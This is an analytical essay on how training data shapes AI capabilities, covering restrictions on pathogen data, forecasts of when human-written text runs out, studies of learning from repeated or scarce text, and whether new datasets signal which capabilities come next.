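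Most countries still have no nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because it is very hard to make enough enriched uranium or plutonium. Secrecy about how to produce these materials has probably helped keep it hard. It also held back peaceful uses, and American companies could do little with nuclear power until Congress loosened the rules in 1954.

Biologists faced a similar choice about restricting information in 2011, after two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. The journals delayed publication, and flu researchers around the world agreed to pause such experiments. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting then favoured publishing in full, partly because nobody had a practical way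 to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and the journals had published both papers by the end of June.

The intervention delayed the papers by about half a year, while the pause in experiments lasted about a year. The publication delay might have been longer if a system of managed access had existed, because without one the results could be shared only with everyone or with almost nobody. But two laboratories had independently got similar results at about the same time, so silencing one would not have kept the finding secret for long.

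Human genome data is the favorite precedent of the proposal's supporters. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has controlled access to it since opening its dbGaP database in 2007. NIH initially made summary statistics public, but withdrew them in 2008 after researchers showed that the statistics could reveal whether a particular person had taken part in a study. It made most of them public again in 2018, after deciding that the risk was small compared with the benefit. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled data.

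The system has let many scientists use sensitive data, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that requests can take months, that some refusals look arbitrary and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The National Academies add that only federal employees decide on dbGaP requests, which many researchers resent. The newer All of Us programme vets researchers more than their projects. They take a course, pass an exam and publish a description of each study, and their institutions accept responsibility for their conduct. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed up.

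A single leak can do more damage to restrictions on pathogen data than to privacy protections for patients' genomes. A privacy system can leak one patient's record and still succeed if it protects most people most of the time, but one leaked copy of a dangerous pathogen dataset could undo the whole restriction.

### When would a restriction cause delay?

Suppose a repository closes a dataset that a developer wants. The developer might look for similar data elsewhere, find an old copy, ask another laboratory, pay for the experiments again, or train on public data and hope that the model infers the rest. The restriction delays the developer only until the quickest of these routes succeeds. A long delay therefore requires five things:

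- The data are scarce, so that no similar collection will do.
- They are costly to remake, in money, time or skill.
- Few people hold them, and all of those people follow the rules.
- A model can't infer what they contain from open data.
- Nobody outside the system has already copied them.

The atomic bomb's design failed the fourth condition, as the Livermore physicists showed, but its fissile material met the second. The bird flu results failed the third because neither team controlled what the other published. Human genome data is hard to recreate because nobody can sequence a person again without that person's DNA.

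For now, new measurements of how pathogens function meet several of the conditions. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes a shortage of functional data (data on what biological molecules and organisms do) as a barrier to better models. Pannu chose data as the point of control because such measurements require a laboratory and experts. In the virus experiments, models inferred little about the missing groups, which is mildly encouraging on the fourth condition, but these models were small and better ones may infer more.

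The second and third conditions are likely to weaken. Automated laboratories would make measurements cheaper, and the biotechnology commission wants the US government to fund a network of them for researchers. Pannu admits that outsiders can see very little of what private laboratories do. Other countries would also need similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in the rest. Bloomfield and colleagues expect governments to cooperate because no country benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities. That is plausible for pandemics, which harm everyone, but governments have often disagreed about who should have access to pathogen data.

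### Why the same approach fails for hacking

An AI model that can break into computer systems poses a comparable problem, but restricting data would do very little to delay it. Programmers have published the code for tens of millions of projects, and security researchers routinely publish the flaws they find so that people can fix them. Anyone can copy all of this, and many developers already have.

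A developer who lost that material could make more. A program can check whether an attack worked by testing whether the attacker reached a protected file, and a simulated network is easy to reset. A model can therefore practise thousands of times a day, much as DeepSeek's model practised mathematics. Most questions in biology have no equivalent automatic check. Testing a prediction about a virus takes an experiment, which may last weeks and needs equipment that few people have.

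The capability has also already arrived. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

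Some data useful for hacking, such as a bank's private source code, do meet the conditions. Keeping that code secret may protect the bank, but it won't stop a model from learning to attack other targets.

### Estimating the delay

Nobody has published a good estimate of how long the Biosecurity Data Levels would delay anything. A simple version would need three quantities, all measured in years from today:

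delay = max(d₁, r) − max(d₀, r)

Here d₀ is the time a developer needs to get enough data without the restriction, d₁ is the time needed with it, and r is the time needed for everything else, such as computing power and skilled staff. A developer can work on the data and everything else at once but needs both, so the total time is the longer of the data time and r.

Suppose that without the restriction, the data would be available immediately (d₀ = 0), and that everything else takes one year. With the restriction, repeating the experiments would take four years, getting the data from another country three, and inferring the missing information from open data two and a half. The quickest route gives d₁ = 2.5, so the capability would arrive after two and a half years instead of one, a delay of a year and a half. Making the experiments twice as expensive would change nothing, because the developer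 wasn't going to repeat them. If everything else took three years, the restriction would cause no delay.

In reality each of these times is uncertain, which shortens the delay more than one might expect. If a single route around a restriction has a 20% chance of opening in any given year, it has even odds of opening within about three years. With four such routes, all independent, the chance that all are still closed after a year is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the restriction has even odds of failing within about nine months. The routes are unlikely to be fully independent, which would lengthen this estimate, but a restriction with many possible routes around it still tends to fail much sooner than any one route would suggest.

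The time also differs between developers. A government with its own laboratories could repeat the experiments fairly quickly, while a small terrorist group probably could not. Pannu thinks pandemic viruses make poor weapons for governments because they are hard to aim, and worries mainly about small groups and individuals. These people could use a model somebody else released, so for them d₁ depends on the fastest developer willing to publish an open-weight model trained on such data.

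Some of the missing numbers can be measured. To test how much models can infer from open data, researchers could train them on growing amounts of it, with and without the restricted data, and see whether the performance gap closes. They would have to do this in a secure environment. Past cases could show how often, and how soon, a second laboratory repeats a sensitive result. Prices for laboratory measurements would show how fast the cost of remaking data is falling. Private data held by companies and governments are harder to account for. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a paper on governing biological models, warns that such datasets leave outsiders unsure what a model trained on them could do.

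An estimate would also need a forecast of when the danger would arise. Pannu says people are bad at predicting what AI will be able to do, but argues that a catastrophe on this scale is worth trying to prevent even if nobody knows when it might happen. That is a fair argument for restrictions that hinder little research, but it doesn't settle how much vaccine research to give up, which depends partly on the length of the delay.

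The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Pannu presents data controls as one way to "delay" an attack, alongside efforts to deter attackers, detect new pathogens early and defend against them, for example by disinfecting indoor air. In 2020, designing the first COVID-19 vaccines took days, but testing and approving them took most of the year. Nine extra months would do very little for a country unless it used them to prepare its factories and plan its trials before an outbreak began.

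## Can data be used to forecast which capabilities come next?

A government can use a delay to prepare only if it has some idea of which capabilities are coming and when. Data might help forecast both. Estimates of how much text remains could show when developers will no longer be able to keep enlarging their training sets, and the datasets researchers are building now could show which capabilities will appear next.

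### How long will the text last?

The best-known forecast comes from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) then moved the date to 2028. The newer calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the stock. Google's index covers roughly 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes a token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
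2. Adjust it. Developers can probably use only 10% to 40% of web text, but they can train on it several times. The usable stock comes to about 300 trillion tokens.
3. Project demand. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The team combined this trend with a second projection based on computing power.
4. Find the year when demand reaches the stock.

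At 2.4-fold annual growth, 10 trillion tokens become 300 trillion in just under four years. The team gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text would reach that point sooner, by 2027 if they used five times the tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

The date moved by four years because the 2022 forecast counted only about 10 trillion tokens of good text, half of it from books, papers and other curated sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and that models could learn from the same text more than once. The 2022 forecast failed because developers found uses for text that the forecasters had assumed wasn't useful, and the 2024 forecast could fail the same way.

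But demand for data grows so fast that even a huge new source would delay a shortage only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding closed social networks and private messages would delay it by about a year and a half. Paying 10 million people to write all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What has happened since 2024

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, 2.4 times as many. However, other Qwen models generated some of Qwen3's training text, and the forecast covers only text written by humans. The leading American companies don't publish their figures. The largest published training sets were still a small fraction of the estimated stock in January 2025, when Elon Musk said that AI models had already exhausted human-made data (Rogelberg, 2025).

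More signs of scarcity appeared in 2026. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million, and that booksellers' trade had grown fivefold within months. This may reflect a shortage of good text, but a US judge's ruling that Anthropic could legally buy and scan books also gave companies a reason to buy them. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. Page counts now overstate how much new human writing there is.

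Some languages are much closer to running out of training text than others. According to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If 1.3% of the 510 trillion tokens were in Chinese, that would be fewer than 7 trillion, about a fifth of what Qwen3 was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites evidence that good text in another language can partly make up for the shortage.

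Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed stock of text and gain as much as they normally would from a hundredfold increase in computing power before improvement levelled off. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), Stanford's AI100 study concluded in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. That same month, AI models proved several famous mathematical conjectures, so overall progress evidently need not slow when scaling brings smaller gains.

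### What is repeated text worth?

The forecast depends on how much a model learns from reading the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out, and fitted this formula:

effective tokens = U + 15U(1 − e^(−r/15))

U is the number of different tokens, and r is the number of passes after the first. Four passes (r = 3) are equivalent to one pass over 3.7U different tokens, and no amount of repetition can be equivalent to more than 16U. In one comparison, a model trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Adding computer code to the training data could also double the effective amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language.

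The formula is too kind to heavy repetition, because it assumes that extra passes can never do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of their repeated runs, among those they could compare, did worse than a single pass over the same text. A second pass was still worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after roughly this many passes:

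passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. If each pass after the first is worth half as much as fresh text, five passes are worth three times the dataset's size in fresh text, and ten are worth five and a half times. These results roughly support the 2024 forecast's two- to fivefold allowance for repetition, although the largest models in the study had only 2 billion parameters.

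Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repeating data hurts large models more. It did when the collection of text was fixed, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the collection grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

### Learning more from less text

Computing power for pretraining has been growing about fourfold a year, but web text only about 3%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how well a developer could train models on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. With the usual methods, models eventually began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. The team raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. It also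 trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. The team estimated that the two changes together needed 5.17 times less text than the usual methods to reach the same error.

Running eight models takes much more compute than running one, but distilling them into a single small model kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling. The data saving was even larger when the team gave an existing model further training in mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method with all 73 billion. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold data saving from an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens.

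Such figures depend heavily on what the new method is compared with. Several teams had found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, learned more from scarce text than ordinary models did. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds stronger weight decay, and the difference mostly disappeared. Hiding random words from a well-tuned ordinary model still helped, but only about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

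All these experiments used tiny collections of text. Qwen3's training set was 180,000 times the size of the one behind the 5.17-fold figure. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist with more text, but nobody has shown this at anything near that scale. Even if it did persist, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would cancel out a fivefold saving in less than two years.

### New datasets as an early sign

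An estimate of how much training text remains can't be used to predict which ability comes next. For biology, the National Academies suggest watching for new datasets, because the availability of good data "can be the leading indicator" of a new AI capability. They recommend that US agencies adopt an "if-then" strategy. If researchers assemble a dataset that could give models a worrying ability, the agencies would start testing models for it. If a model acquires the ability, the agencies would watch for attempts to use it.

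They reason that a model of biology has to learn from measurements, which someone has to make first. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report, adds that some dangerous capabilities had not arrived, in part because the data to teach them did not exist.

New datasets are more useful for predicting which capabilities might come next than when they will arrive. The Protein Data Bank opened 49 years before AlphaFold 2, and many datasets never lead to a breakthrough. Forecasts based on datasets will therefore include false alarms, but these matter little if they only lead to some extra testing. Failing to predict a capability is a bigger problem, and it can happen when a company builds a dataset privately, without outsiders knowing.

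### Do checkable tasks come first?

Wei expects the order in which capabilities arrive to depend on how easily a program can check the answers. In 2025 he predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that has his five properties of checkable tasks. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by generating candidates, scoring them and building on the best, so it needs no examples of the right answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025 and expected creative and strategic work to lag.

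Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The solved benchmarks are therefore a biased sample, and AI's success on them is weak evidence of how it does on other tasks. The prediction is also hard to disprove because it covers only "solvable" problems, and anyone can call a problem unsolvable if AI fails to solve it.

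*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that hard-to-check tasks have too little in common to form one category. A commenter on the essay predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to check long before it takes over the others. A drug trial, for instance, is expensive but gives a fairly clear answer, while critics may never agree on which of two novels is better.

The two approaches' predictions differ most for tasks that have plenty of examples or a quick check, but not both. Fluent prose arrived early, as the data approach would predict, since it had plenty of examples but no quick check. Proofs of open conjectures could be checked quickly but lacked plentiful examples, and they arrived in 2026, as Wei would predict. Protein folding fits both approaches because an archive of measured structures is both a training set and an answer key, and Wei says people can make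 a task checkable by preparing an answer key.

Wei gives data a larger role than his law suggests. In a talk at Stanford, summarised in *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, he said that AI improves faster at tasks with abundant data, unless a single clear measure of success lets models generate their own. The investment firm Founder Collective illustrates his approach with Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Translation into widely spoken languages meets all his conditions, but translation into Tlingit lacks the data. The National Academies accept that games need no recorded examples, so they and Wei now disagree mostly about how many other tasks can be learned without them.

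### Five tasks as they looked in 2015

One way to test the data explanation is to rate several tasks on the five properties of a field's data, as it stood in 2015. In the table, 2 is favourable and 0 is unfavourable. Every rating is a judgement, and a reasonable person could differ by a point on many of them.

| Task | Existing stock | Curation | Legal access | Automatic checker | Cheap new data | Total | When AI reached a good standard |
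|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2015: fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet |
| Translation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2016: Google's neural translation between major languages |
| Mathematics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2024: silver-medal standard at the Olympiad |
| Music | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2023: complete songs with convincing vocals |
| Household robots | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Not yet reliable in late 2026 |

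Images and translation score 1 for checking because a program could check an answer only by comparing it with a person's. Mathematics had strict proof checkers but few formal proofs, which experts wrote by hand. Robots score 2 for legal access because anyone could record their own robot.

The five tasks make ten pairs. The totals order eight pairs correctly, tie one, and get one wrong by placing mathematics ahead of music. Curation is the most accurate single factor, with eight pairs right and none wrong. The existing stock and the cost of new data each get seven right and none wrong. The checker gets five right and three wrong, and legal access gets three right and five wrong.

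Having a checker is a poor predictor because mathematics ranks highest on that measure, but in 2015 no model could write proofs good enough for a checker to reward. Once models could, having a checker helped mathematics overtake the other fields. Checkers may therefore predict which abilities will go furthest better than they predict which will appear first. Curation's success as a predictor is also ambiguous, since researchers tend to organise data for problems they think they can soon solve. Curation is therefore useful for forecasting even where it doesn't cause the progress.

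Hindsight could easily have produced this result. Anyone who fills in the table now knows the order in which the capabilities arrived, and image labelling had already arrived by 2015. New mathematical data gets a 0 for cost because experts had to write formal proofs, but someone who foresaw models practising against proof checkers would have given it a 2. The result depends just as much on the standard chosen for each task. Household robots come first if cleaning a floor is enough, because robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002. The table illustrates the method but can't validate it, since it covers only five tasks, all picked because their histories are well known.

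### Predictions that could fail

A fairer test is to make predictions now. These three follow from the evidence on data, and none is safe.

- By the end of 2028, somebody will publish an experiment that needs at least five times less text than the usual methods, using a collection of 100 billion tokens or more. If the best attempts at that size save only a factor of two, the small experiments were a poor guide and the shortage of text matters more than they suggest.
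- By the end of 2029, a robot will load a dishwasher correctly in at least 90% of attempts, in homes that were not part of its training, in a test that its maker does not run. Robots would now score about 6 in the table instead of 2, because companies have collected far more recordings and simulators can check some of the results. If robots still fail after another tenfold increase in recordings, more data of the same kind was not what they needed.
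- At the end of 2028, fluent speakers will still find clearly more errors in AI translations into Tlingit than into French. If they don't, and nobody has assembled a large new collection of Tlingit text, then general models can make up for missing examples much better than the data explanation implies.
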